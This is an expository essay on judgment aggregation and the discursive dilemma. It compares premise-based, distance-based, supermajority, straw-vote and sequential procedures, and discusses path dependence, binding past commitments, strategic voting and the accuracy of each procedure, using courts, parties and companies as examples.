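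List describes two opposed views of what a group should decide. On the minimal liberal account, the group often needs to agree only on what to do, and its members can keep their reasons private. On the comprehensive deliberative account, it should also decide its reasons publicly, so that it can justify its actions when challenged and people can check them for coherence. Many real groups have reason to use both approaches. The legislature loses little by not stating its reasons for one park, but if a court gave no reasons, other people would have little idea how to avoid the next lawsuit.

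### Choosing the nearest consistent set

Distance-based rules use the members' complete judgment sets, without requiring anyone to name the premises. The group lists every consistent judgment set, measures how far each one is from the members' own, and adopts the nearest. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions that two sets answer differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the idea comes from computer science, where researchers wanted to combine conflicting databases or sensor readings into one consistent body of information.

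Four judgment sets are consistent with the contract doctrine:

| Contract, breach, liable | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority judgments, "yes, yes, no", have a total distance of only 3, but they violate the doctrine. Majority judgments always have the smallest possible total, so a distance-based rule adopts them whenever they are consistent.

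For the three judges, the rule produces a three-way tie between the judges' own sets. Minimizing the largest distance instead of the total leaves the same three sets tied at 2. A court could break ties in the defendant's favor, but this would settle the verdict and not the reasons, since B's and C's sets both deny liability. If the presiding judge broke the tie, the court would give up anonymity. Even without a tie-break, the procedure gives up independence, because it compares whole sets of opinions instead of deciding each question separately.

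The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Judges A and C disagree about liability only because they disagree about whether there was a valid contract, yet the Hamming distance between them is 2. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one set of judgments into the other. On this measure A is one change away from B and one from C, while B and C are two changes apart. The totals for the four sets, in the order of the table, become 2, 3, 3 and 4. The tie disappears and the court finds the defendant liable, as it does under the premise-based procedure. The results match because, on this agenda, the new measure counts only disagreements about the contract and the breach. Choosing it therefore has much the same effect as labeling those two propositions premises.

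Twenty unconnected yes-or-no questions allow more than a million consistent judgment sets, and connections among the questions can make the one nearest to the members' judgments very hard to compute. Umberto Grandi's average-voter rule reduces the computation by considering only the sets that members submitted. The three judges would still face a tie under this rule, because the tied sets are the three they submitted.

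### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also keep voting on every question but accept a proposition only if a large enough supermajority supports it. If the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda contains k propositions, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. In the contract case k is 3, so more than two-thirds of the members must support a proposition.

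The reasoning extends the earlier point that any two majorities have a member in common. Suppose more than two-thirds of a group accept each of three propositions. Then fewer than a third reject each one, so the members who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts all three, and since that member is consistent, the propositions must be compatible. List and Pettit's original version of the rule set k equal to the number of questions on the agenda, which is stricter than necessary. If a court hears two unrelated contract cases together, with six questions in all, the original rule requires more than five-sixths of the judges to agree, while Dietrich and List's later rule still requires only more than two-thirds.

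On a court of three, more than two-thirds means all three judges. They agree unanimously on nothing, so the court takes no position. Larger groups can also end up with odd gaps. Suppose five of nine judges accept both premises, two accept only the contract, and two accept only the breach. Seven judges find a contract and seven find a breach, which is above the threshold, but five find the defendant liable and four deny it, so neither side meets the threshold. The court therefore accepts both premises but reaches no verdict. If it infers from them that she is liable, it restores deductive closure but gives up systematicity, because it has accepted one proposition by inference and the others by vote.

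List suggests that supermajority rules may suit bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council. The risk is stalemate, because a small minority can block a judgment on any issue.

For the three judges, the procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | yes | yes | no | consistency |
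| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | independence |
| Conclusion-based | no position | no position | no | completeness and systematicity |
| Distance-based (Hamming) | tie | tie | tie | independence |
| Distance-based (Duddy and Piggins) | yes | yes | yes | independence |
| More than two-thirds | no position | no position | no position | completeness |

### Straw votes

Under all these rules, the members' opinions mechanically determine the group's position, except when there is a tie. In Pettit's straw-vote procedure, by contrast, the members vote provisionally and deal with contradictions themselves. In his example, three members vote on p, on q, and on "p and q", and only B accepts all three.

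| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |

The procedure has five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier results.
3. If it is, they adopt it, at least provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of results that contradict one another.
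5. They remove the contradiction by rejecting one or more of those results.

A and B carry p, and the members adopt it provisionally. B and C carry q, which is compatible with p, so they adopt that too. Then A and C vote down "p and q", and the check reveals a contradiction. The smallest contradictory set contains all three results. The members now have to talk, and there are four consistent packages on which they could settle:

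| Package | Results the group must overturn | Who already holds it |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, "p and q" | the vote on "p and q" | B |
| p, not q, not "p and q" | the vote on q | A |
| not p, q, not "p and q" | the vote on p | C |
| not p, not q, not "p and q" | the votes on p and on q | nobody |

Voting on the packages would not help unless somebody gave way, since each member would presumably vote for the package she already holds. If nobody gives way, Pettit says, the members fail as a group agent and may have to dissolve the group. The straw-vote procedure can therefore end in deadlock, unlike a sequential priority procedure, in which the earlier votes on p and q would automatically settle the third question.

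Groups can divide this work in many ways. A committee might check the results for consistency and then call for reconsideration, recommend which result to drop, or even make that decision itself. It could also list the consistent packages of judgments before any vote and let the members choose among them. List and Pettit compare such a committee to a company's directors, who have implicit authority to keep the company from contradicting itself, though shareholders may revolt. Giving one person this power relaxes anonymity, but she is far from being a dictator if she may use it only when the results conflict and members may appeal her decision.

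Pettit thinks that a group which settles its views in this way constructs them for itself. A group that follows a dictator, or adopts the majority's answer to every question, takes over a ready-made set of views. When A, B and C face their contradiction, no ready-made set will do. Their votes leave four packages open, each with at least one answer that a majority voted against, so the group has to choose among them or, in Pettit's phrase, make up its mind.

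This argument fits the straw-vote procedure better than the mechanical rules. A premise-based court also overrides a majority, but once it has adopted the rule, the judges' votes determine the answer just as they do under majority voting, so the court itself contributes only the choice of rule. Even with straw votes, the group's position need not stay at odds with majority opinion. If B persuades A that q is true, majorities accept p, q and "p and q", and the group's position matches majority opinion on every question. The group has still reached that position by noticing a contradiction and reasoning about how to resolve it, which no single round of voting could do.

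### When disagreement runs along one line

Majority voting gives consistent judgments if the members' opinions differ in a sufficiently orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) identified one such pattern, unidimensional alignment. It holds if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The order may run from left to right politically, from secular to religious, or from cautious to bold, but it must be the same for every question.

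An example in List's later review of the field can be applied to the government's questions about the deficit and health care:

| | Can we afford a deficit? | If we can, should we spend more on health care? | Should we spend more on health care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Member 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 5 | no | yes | yes |
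| Majority | no | yes | no |

The members are in order of their enthusiasm for health care spending, and each column changes from one answer to the other only once. The majority on each question therefore consists of at least three members in a row from one end of the order, so it always includes Member 3, in the middle. The majority's judgments are the same as hers, and they are consistent because hers are. If the group has an even number of members, the majority shares any judgment on which the two middle members agree, and the vote is tied where they disagree.

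No such line exists for the three judges. If one did, the judge in the middle would agree with the majority on every question, but A dissents on liability, B on the breach, and C on the contract.

Alignment doesn't require the members to hold similar opinions. Members 1 and 5 disagree about everything, and the group would stay aligned if more people with either member's views joined. List also proved that, for aligned groups, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic procedure whose judgment sets are always consistent, deductively closed and, apart from ties, complete.

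Dietrich and List later showed that a weaker condition, value restriction, is enough. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. On the contract agenda, a court that takes a majority vote on every question cannot contradict itself if at least one of the three views held by Judges A, B and C has no supporters. This is true even of a court of a hundred judges deeply split between A's view and B's, provided that nobody holds C's.

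Relying on such patterns means giving up universal domain. A group may happen to divide along a single dimension, and discussion may help its members see their disagreement in the same terms. List and Pettit are wary of assuming that it will, citing legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how discussion can polarize groups.

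## Deciding one question at a time and keeping past commitments

Few groups settle all their connected questions in one sitting. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January to cut taxes if it wins office, and in June to raise defense spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending on everything else. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, the two earlier votes leave only one consistent answer, and a majority may not want to give it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows how three members might vote in a slightly different version of the story, and the same pattern fits this one:

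| | January: cut taxes? | June: raise defense spending? | September: cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no, cut it | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's budget adds up. B would pay for the tax cut out of defense spending, and C would not cut taxes at all. The party's budget does not add up, so the party faces a discursive dilemma spread over nine months.

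Pettit expects groups to meet the dilemma in this form much more often than in the form that judges face. Members often vote for private reasons and never agree on any premises, so a single vote has nothing to contradict. But each result goes on the record, and sooner or later past results bear on a new question. Pettit says a party would become a "laughing-stock" if it ignored its past commitments and promised lower taxes along with more spending on defense and everything else.

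### Letting earlier answers settle later ones

A sequential priority procedure prevents the contradiction by giving earlier answers priority over later ones. As List defines it, the group puts the propositions on its agenda in order and works through them:

1. Take the next proposition.
2. If the propositions accepted so far entail it, accept it. If they entail its negation, accept the negation. The majority's opinion makes no difference.
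3. Otherwise, vote, and accept what the majority accepts.
4. Go back to step 1 until no propositions are left.

A group that follows this procedure can never contradict itself, because step 2 adds only what follows from the propositions it has accepted, and step 3 adds a proposition only when they do not rule it out. In September, the party would therefore cut other spending, even though B and C object.

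In the contract case, Judges A and B find a valid contract, A and C find a breach, and B and C deny liability. The procedure gives these results:

| Order of questions | First answer, by vote | Second answer, by vote | Third answer, by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | valid contract | breach | liable |
| Liability, contract, breach | not liable | valid contract | no breach |
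| Liability, breach, contract | not liable | breach | no valid contract |

The first order is the premise-based procedure, which List treats as a special case of deciding one question at a time. In the second order, the court denies liability and finds a contract. Under the legal doctrine it must then hold that there was no breach, although two of the three judges think there was. The agenda allows six orders, and in each the court overrules the majority on the last question. The three possible results match the three judges' own opinions, with A's in the first row, B's in the second and C's in the third. In this case, whoever sets the order in effect chooses which judge's opinion becomes the court's.

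### Path dependence and the power to set the order

A procedure is path-dependent if the order of the questions can change its result while everyone's opinions stay the same. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002, journal version 2004), List works out when this happens. Suppose a group would give a definite answer to each question considered alone. Then two orders can lead it to opposite answers on some proposition if and only if those separate answers are inconsistent with one another. So order matters in just the cases where a majority vote on every question would produce a discursive dilemma.

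List illustrates this with a government of three. One member wants to spend more on education and health care, another on education and defense, and the third on health care and defense. Nobody wants to raise taxes, and everyone agrees that without a tax increase the government can afford any two of the spending increases but not all three.

If the government takes up taxes in January, it unanimously rules out an increase. It approves more money for education in February and for health care in March, but in April it must turn down more money for defense, which two of the three members support. If it leaves taxes until last, it approves all three spending increases, each by two votes to one, and must then raise taxes against the wishes of every member. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get more defense spending by leaving taxes until the end. To do this reliably, she has to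 know how the others will vote and work out the result of each order. She has no such power if the majority's opinions happen to be consistent.

List shows, as a consequence of the 2002 impossibility theorem, that no voting rule can guarantee the same result whatever order the questions are decided in if it gives all members equal weight, works for every combination of consistent opinions and always settles every question. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) considers rules that require the same level of support for every proposition. On an agenda like the contract case, unanimity is the only such rule whose result never depends on the order, but it leaves many questions open.

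Individuals can be path-dependent too. In another of List's examples, a man is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that, if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime and that, if so, it is justifiable. Depending on which pair of beliefs he considers first, he ends up for or against national service by valid reasoning. He can avoid this by making his beliefs consistent, but a government can have the problem even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

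Some orders are nevertheless better than others. Dietrich and List describe a government that must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether action against it is justified if and only if it has them, and whether to take action. Two of the three members think there are no weapons, two accept the principle, and two favor action. If the government starts with the weapons and the principle, it decides against action. If it starts with the action and the principle, it concludes that the weapons exist, because those two judgments imply it. Both results are consistent, but only the first order bases the policy on the majority's view of the facts.

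List therefore describes path dependence as either a virtue or a vice. It lets a group give some propositions more weight than others, as a state does when it puts its constitution above ordinary law, but it also lets an agenda setter steer the outcome. A group can reduce this danger by fixing the order of questions before anyone knows how members will vote, or by deciding matters of fact before the policies that depend on them. Neither method helps the party much, since events often determine which question comes next.

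### Going back on an earlier decision

The party could also solve its September problem by withdrawing one of its promises. List mentions a rule of priority to the present, under which the group keeps its latest vote and revises its earlier judgments to fit. This rule alone doesn't determine which promise to withdraw, because the vote against cutting other spending conflicts only with the combination of the tax cut and the defense increase. Pettit's straw-vote procedure leaves that choice to discussion.

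Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes revoke an earlier judgment, but argues that it cannot do so as a general practice, because nobody could take seriously a group that dropped its commitments whenever a new majority found them inconvenient. This is a good reason to let past decisions usually stand. It gives much less guidance about any particular decision, because a party that abandoned its tax promise this year could still have an excellent record overall.

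Legal systems combine the two priority rules. If two ordinary statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later one, so a legislature can reverse an earlier decision by passing a new law. If a statute conflicts with the constitution, the constitution prevails even if it is older. Courts have varied in how firmly they hold to their own precedents. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, long treated its earlier decisions as binding on itself, but in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when this seemed right. The US Supreme Court was not bound in this way when, in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it refused to apply to public schools the "separate but equal" doctrine it had accepted in 1896.

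Dietrich and List cite constitutional amendments, which usually take more votes than ordinary laws, as an example of a group setting a higher threshold for more important propositions. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can block it. The country banned alcohol by amendment in 1919 and needed another amendment to lift the ban in 1933. A high threshold protects earlier decisions from brief shifts in opinion, but it can also preserve a decision that most people no longer support.

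New information raises a further difficulty, because a group's judgments can depend on whether its members revise their own opinions and vote again or the group revises its existing judgments directly. Ideally, both methods would give the same result. Suppose that two of five judges find both a contract and a breach, one finds only a contract, and two find neither. By majority vote the court finds a valid contract, no breach and no liability, which is consistent. The judges then learn, from a source they all trust, that the defendant is not liable. The court already held this, so revising its judgments directly changes nothing. But the two judges who found both a contract and a breach must give up at least one of those findings. If both decide that there was no contract, a new vote goes four to one against the contract, reversing the court's earlier judgment.

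Dietrich and List have proved that this problem is general. If the propositions on an agenda are sufficiently interconnected, then under mild assumptions about how a rational agent revises its judgments, no aggregation procedure with the standard properties guarantees that the two ways of revising give the same result. A group that reopens a question therefore has to decide whether to poll its members again or reason from its own past judgments.

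### Reporting, avowing and pledging

Other people often need to know whether a group will keep to its record. Pettit approaches this by asking what excuses speakers leave themselves for not acting as they said they would. Suppose a man says he intends to sell his house and then keeps it. If he was only reporting his intention, as he might report a neighbor's, he can say that he misread his own mind or that he has since changed it. Someone who avows an attitude gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges it gives up both.

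| | "I was mistaken about my own attitude" | "I have changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | available | available |
| Avowing | given up | available |
| Pledging | given up | given up |

With each excuse that speakers give up, they have more to lose by not acting as they said, so others have more reason to believe them. But a pledge doesn't rule out every excuse. In his lecture outline *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, Pettit allows that someone who has promised to do something may still give a broken leg as an excuse for not doing it.

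Pettit argues that groups are well placed to avow. An organized group has an authorized voice, meaning a person or procedure whose statements the members accept as fixing what the group thinks and intends. When the party's conference votes for a tax cut, the vote creates the party's intention instead of describing an existing one, so the party cannot later claim that the conference was mistaken about what the party intended. If a press officer announces a tax cut that the conference never approved, the party can still disown the statement, and the dispute will be about who was entitled to speak for it. Pettit's argument depends on members and outsiders agreeing on which voice is authorized.

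A group can promise to keep an intention but not a belief. A political party can promise to cut taxes even if it loses enthusiasm for the idea, but it cannot promise to keep believing that tax cuts will increase growth, because its beliefs should follow evidence that it does not control. Pettit says the same of desires that rest on some attractive feature of the thing desired, since the thing may turn out to lack that feature. A group can have a reason to keep an intention that does not depend on the intention's original merits, because it benefits when others rely on its word.

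A bank that lends to a company for twenty years needs a commitment from the company, not just the present directors' good intentions, because the company will still exist when the loan is due and most of those directors will have left. A company that breaks a contract faces a legal penalty as well as a loss of reputation, but somebody must first be able to make commitments on its behalf. Pettit thinks groups also make many commitments by silence. If everyone expects a company to respect property and tell the truth, and it never says otherwise, others can hold it to those norms as if it had pledged to follow them.

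Pettit contrasts a party with the population at large. An opinion poll may find that most people want lower taxes, more defense spending and more spending on everything else. A party with those views could be accused of going back on its word, but the population could not, because it has no voice with which to make a commitment. Each promise a party makes takes a later choice away from its members. Once it has pledged both the tax cut and the defense increase, it has already settled the question it will face three months later, in September.

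### What members owe to decisions made before they joined

Someone who joined the party in July voted on neither promise, yet in September she has to abide by both. She knew the party's record when she joined, and she can resign. People born under a constitution never chose it and may be unable to leave the country.

Thomas Jefferson gave the classic argument against binding later generations in a letter to James Madison from Paris in September 1789. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and enjoy its produce but may not burden it after their deaths. He reasoned that no generation can charge its debts to those who occupy the land after it, because no individual can do so. From mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and he concluded that public debts, laws and constitutions should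 all lapse after that time.

He anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal laws they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal a law would be as good as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. Since opponents can block a repeal, a law that expires on its own leaves the living freer than one they must organize to remove. This point applies especially to constitutions that need a supermajority to amend.

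Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit the improvements of the dead as well as their debts, and that some debts, such as those incurred to win independence, mainly benefit later generations. Laws that expired on a fixed date would also make property insecure as the date approached. His deepest objection was that majority rule binds a minority only if everyone has at some point agreed to it. If tacit agreement does not count, each person who comes of age must either consent expressly or be free of every law. Jefferson's own proposal, which lets a majority of the living decide for all of them, therefore needs the same tacit agreement that he refused to recognize between generations.

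Later defenders of constitutions compared them to self-control. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used Homer's Ulysses as a model. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore anything he said while he could hear it. A person who foresees his own irrationality can rationally restrict his later choices. A people might use a constitution in the same way, for instance to keep a frightened majority from jailing its critics.

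In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes added that constitutional rules enable as well as restrain. Rules about elections, terms of office and lawmaking make it possible for a population to make decisions at all, much as the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. A generation that had to design its legislature from nothing would have less freedom to govern itself, because it would first need some way to decide on the design. This fits the account of group agency, on which people need an organizational structure to act as a group agent. But Holmes's argument justifies inheriting rules for how to decide much better than it justifies inheriting decisions about what to do, such as Prohibition, which did not enable anyone to govern.

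Elster later came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that constitution makers often aim to bind other people, such as political rivals or later generations, rather than themselves. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would rob him of his judgment, whereas people who entrench a bill of rights foresee that later citizens will disagree in good faith about what rights require. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious faith after a long struggle, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return and she asks for the key, it is far from obvious that the friend respects her by refusing, because she has not lost her judgment and her present doubts may be as reasonable as her earlier conviction.

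Waldron's objection is strongest where the earlier decision settled a question that reasonable people still dispute. It is weaker against a rule that fixes the date of the next election, because incumbents have an obvious motive to postpone it. It barely applies to the bank's loan, because the company's new directors owe something to an outsider that has already lent the money.

### Does rationality require consistency over time?

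Even if later members have no moral duty to honor old decisions, a group that keeps dropping them might seem irrational. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe that some theorists, including the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, want a political community's choices to show the constancy and coherence we hope for in a single person. Dworkin calls this virtue integrity. The comparison assumes that rationality requires a single person to be constant.

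Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons*, denies this. On his view, the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment, or time-slice. In judging whether you are rational, we should treat your earlier and later selves much like two different people, and what you thought yesterday has no special authority over what you should think now. Hedden (2015), in *Time-slice rationality*, therefore rejects conditionalization, the principle that a person's new degrees of belief should result from updating the old ones on new evidence, and would replace it with a principle about what the person should believe at the present moment.

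Applied to groups, this view implies that the party in September is irrational if it still accepts the tax cut and the defense increase while refusing to cut anything else, because those judgments conflict now. If it drops the tax cut, its judgments are consistent and it has broken no rule of rationality, however often it reverses itself. Pettit's warning still applies in another form, since a party that wants voters to trust it today has a reason today to keep its promises. The view also gives Jefferson no special support. If a person's past self has no authority over her present self, then a constitution that outlives its makers is in the same position as a resolution she made last week, and whether anyone has died makes no difference in either case.

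Hedden's critics argue that some rational requirements extend over time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, holds that these requirements govern processes, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not undermine them. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such requirement, to fill in the details of partial plans. The church that lost its building has only a partial plan when its council votes to rebuild. At later meetings the council must choose a site, an architect and a budget, and if it treated the original vote as another body's opinion, it might never hire a builder. A defender of Hedden can answer that the resolution is still in force at each meeting, so the council has a present intention to rebuild and a present reason to choose the means. This answer works only while the council keeps the resolution in force, and the two sides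 disagree about whether rationality gives it any reason to do so apart from the merits of rebuilding.

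## What members give up: overruled majorities, strategic votes and accuracy

### A decision that every member opposes

A group that keeps its judgments consistent must sometimes overrule most of its members, and it can end up overruling all of them. List and Pettit describe a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. The employees will make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and they can each bear the loss of pay. Three workers hold these views:

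| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, but each worker rejects a different premise and so opposes the sacrifice. If the company uses the premise-based procedure, it buys the guard and all three workers lose their pay rise.

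One can fairly ask how this can be the group's position when none of its members holds it. An ordinary majority decision at least has a majority behind it, whereas nobody wanted this result. Defenders of the procedure can reply that the workers all agreed that the three tests should settle the matter, and that they can all see that the group has found the tests met. Worker 1 can consistently say that the company is buying the guard, explain the company's reasons, and add that she personally expects the guard to fail. According to List, people who want groups to decide their reasons publicly may regard the loss of responsiveness as a gain, because the group's conclusion then follows from reasons the group has adopted.

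This reply explains how the decision can belong to the group, but it doesn't show that the workers should stick to that decision. If they had promised a safety inspector to decide by the three tests, they would have a reason to do so despite their shared reluctance. If they answer only to one another, the procedure has no authority except what they give it, and all three would happily suspend it. They could instead drop one of the premises, but each has the same support, so they can't use the votes to choose which.

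### Voting against one's own opinion

A worker who dislikes the result can also change it without persuading anyone. If Worker 1 says that the danger is not serious, although she believes it is, that premise loses by two votes to one and she keeps her pay rise.

Judges B and C could also gain by lying in the contract case. If all three judges vote honestly on the premises, the court holds the defendant liable, which B and C think is wrong. But if B, who finds a contract but no breach, falsely denies that there was a contract, only A votes that there was one, and the defendant wins. C could get the same result by falsely denying the breach. If the court instead voted directly on liability, nobody would gain by lying, because B and C would get the verdict they want by voting honestly and A could not change it.

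Judge B doesn't need to know how her colleagues will vote. If she cares only about the verdict and thinks the defendant is not liable, voting no on both premises never makes her preferred verdict less likely and sometimes makes it more likely. Dietrich and List call members with this motivation outcome-oriented. Reason-oriented members care first about the group getting the premises right, as they see it. A reason-oriented Judge B would not deny the contract, because that would sacrifice a finding she believes is correct to change a verdict that matters less to her.

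Dietrich and List prove that if every member is outcome-oriented and votes accordingly, the premise-based procedure always gives the same conclusion as a direct vote. In the contract case, A votes yes on both premises while B and C vote no on both, so the defendant wins by two to one on each. The verdict matches that of a direct vote, but the court has declared that there was neither a contract nor a breach, although two of its three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach. Anyone who relied on the court's reasons to draft the next contract would be misled. Outcome-oriented workers would likewise vote unanimously against all three premises, so the company would never reach the decision they all oppose.

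The premise-based procedure overrules a majority on the conclusion only if enough members vote as they believe, because they care about the reasons or about honesty. *Groups as fictional agents* treats members' strategic choices about how to vote as evidence against the idea that a group mind produces the result.

List mentions two ways open discussion might discourage lying. A member who misrepresents her views risks exposure, which could damage her reputation and her cause, and people who deliberate together may come to think more about what the group needs. The risk of exposure should be an especially strong deterrent in a court that publishes its opinions, since Judge B would have to write a convincing argument that there was no contract. It gives little protection in a secret ballot. List leaves open how far a group can rely on either effect.

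### Why consistent procedures invite manipulation

Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate, which depends only on the procedure, from the incentive, which also depends on what members want. A procedure is manipulable if, for some combination of members' opinions, a member who disagrees with the group's judgment on a proposition could change that judgment to match her own by misreporting her opinions on that proposition or others.

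In 2007 Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that a procedure that accepts every combination of consistent and complete judgment sets is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and monotonicity means that an additional supporter never turns the group against a proposition. Independence is necessary because, if the court's view on liability depends on what the judges say about the contract, a judge can sometimes change that view by misreporting her opinion on the contract. The premise-based procedure is independent on the premises, so a judge can't get her own view on the contract accepted by lying. It is not independent on the conclusion, so she can sometimes change the verdict on liability by lying about the contract.

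Independence is also the main cause of the discursive dilemma, so procedures that protect against lying tend to produce inconsistent group judgments. Dietrich and List show that when chains of inference connect every proposition on the agenda to every other, dictatorship is the only non-manipulable procedure that always gives consistent and complete judgments, apart from procedures that fix some answer in advance whatever the members think. They compare this to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which every non-dictatorial way of electing one winner from three or more candidates sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

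The result applies to the contract case if the judges also vote on the legal doctrine that connects the premises to the verdict. If they all take the doctrine for granted, the court can avoid the result by requiring a unanimous vote to find a contract, a breach or liability. That rule gives consistent and complete judgments on this agenda, and the judges cannot manipulate it.

Dietrich and List's 2026 theorems on quantities exclude that escape by requiring pairwise neutrality, which forbids a built-in preference for one side. On a non-simple problem, no non-manipulable procedure satisfies pairwise neutrality, universality, collective rationality and anonymity together. This follows because non-manipulability implies issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, and their earlier theorem shows that these cannot be combined with the other requirements.

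Their panel of three economic forecasters shows how a member can manipulate an average. Expert 1 estimates productivity at 116 thousand euros per worker, and the panel's average is 103 thousand. If she reports 155 thousand, the average rises to 116 thousand, her own estimate. She cannot move the median, 106 thousand, closer to her estimate. Any report above 106 thousand leaves the median unchanged, and a lower one moves it further from her estimate.

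But the panel's three medians contradict one another. Suppose it avoids this by multiplying the median productivity by the median number of workers, which gives a GDP forecast of 2,756 billion euros. Expert 1 expects 2,900 billion. She thinks there will be 25 million workers, but if she reports 27.4 million, that becomes the median and the GDP forecast rises to about 2,900 billion. By her estimates, this makes the GDP forecast more accurate but the worker forecast less accurate.

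### Which procedure is more often right

Many questions, such as whether there was a breach, have a right answer that does not depend on the vote. On such questions, an overruled member may care more about whether the group got the answer right than about whether her vote counted.

The usual starting point is Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem. It assumes that each member has the same chance, greater than one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that members' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three such members, each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time.

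The contract case involves two such questions and a third that depends on them. Suppose each judge has a 0.7 chance of being right about the contract and a separate 0.7 chance of being right about the breach. If there was a contract and a breach, the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable when both majorities are right, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.784, or about 0.61. In a direct vote on liability, each judge must be right about both premises to vote correctly, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A majority of the three judges is also right about 0.49 of the time.

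Now suppose that there was a contract but no breach. The premise-based procedure errs only if the majority is right about the contract and wrong about the breach, so it is correct with probability 1 − 0.784 × 0.216, or about 0.83. In a direct vote, a judge errs only if she herself is right about the contract and wrong about the breach, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each judge therefore votes correctly with probability 0.79, and the majority does so with probability of about 0.89.

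The gap changes as the group grows:

| Members | Both premises true: premise-based | Both premises true: conclusion-based | One premise false: premise-based | One premise false: conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 101 | above 0.99 | 0.42 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Large groups do very well by voting on the premises. If they vote directly on the conclusion, they get worse at recognizing a true one as they grow, because each member's chance of being right about it is slightly below one half. Adding members magnifies this bias towards error, just as it magnifies competence.

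When a premise is false, the direct vote has an advantage because members can reach the right verdict by mistake. A judge who overlooks a contract that exists and imagines a breach that never happened still votes correctly against liability. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model these calculations follow, distinguish reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it for any reasons. In *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), they found that the premise-based procedure is always superior if only the right reasons count. Whenever a majority of members are each right about both premises, a majority is also right about each premise, but the reverse does not always hold.

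If a group only needs to reach the right decision, whatever its reasons, the premise-based procedure is still usually better, but not always. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz apply the comparison to tenure decisions, which again depend on both teaching and research. Voting directly on tenure does better when the department is small, its members are not very good judges, and few candidates meet either standard. Many candidates are then unworthy, and voters will often reject them even when they misjudge their teaching or research.

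If three judges each have a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, and each premise is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, the premise-based procedure and the direct vote are almost equally accurate. Both give the correct verdict about 81 percent of the time, with the direct vote ahead by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The premise-based procedure leads by 70 percent to 63 if each premise is true in 80 percent of cases, and the direct vote leads by 93 percent to 90 if each is true in 20 percent.

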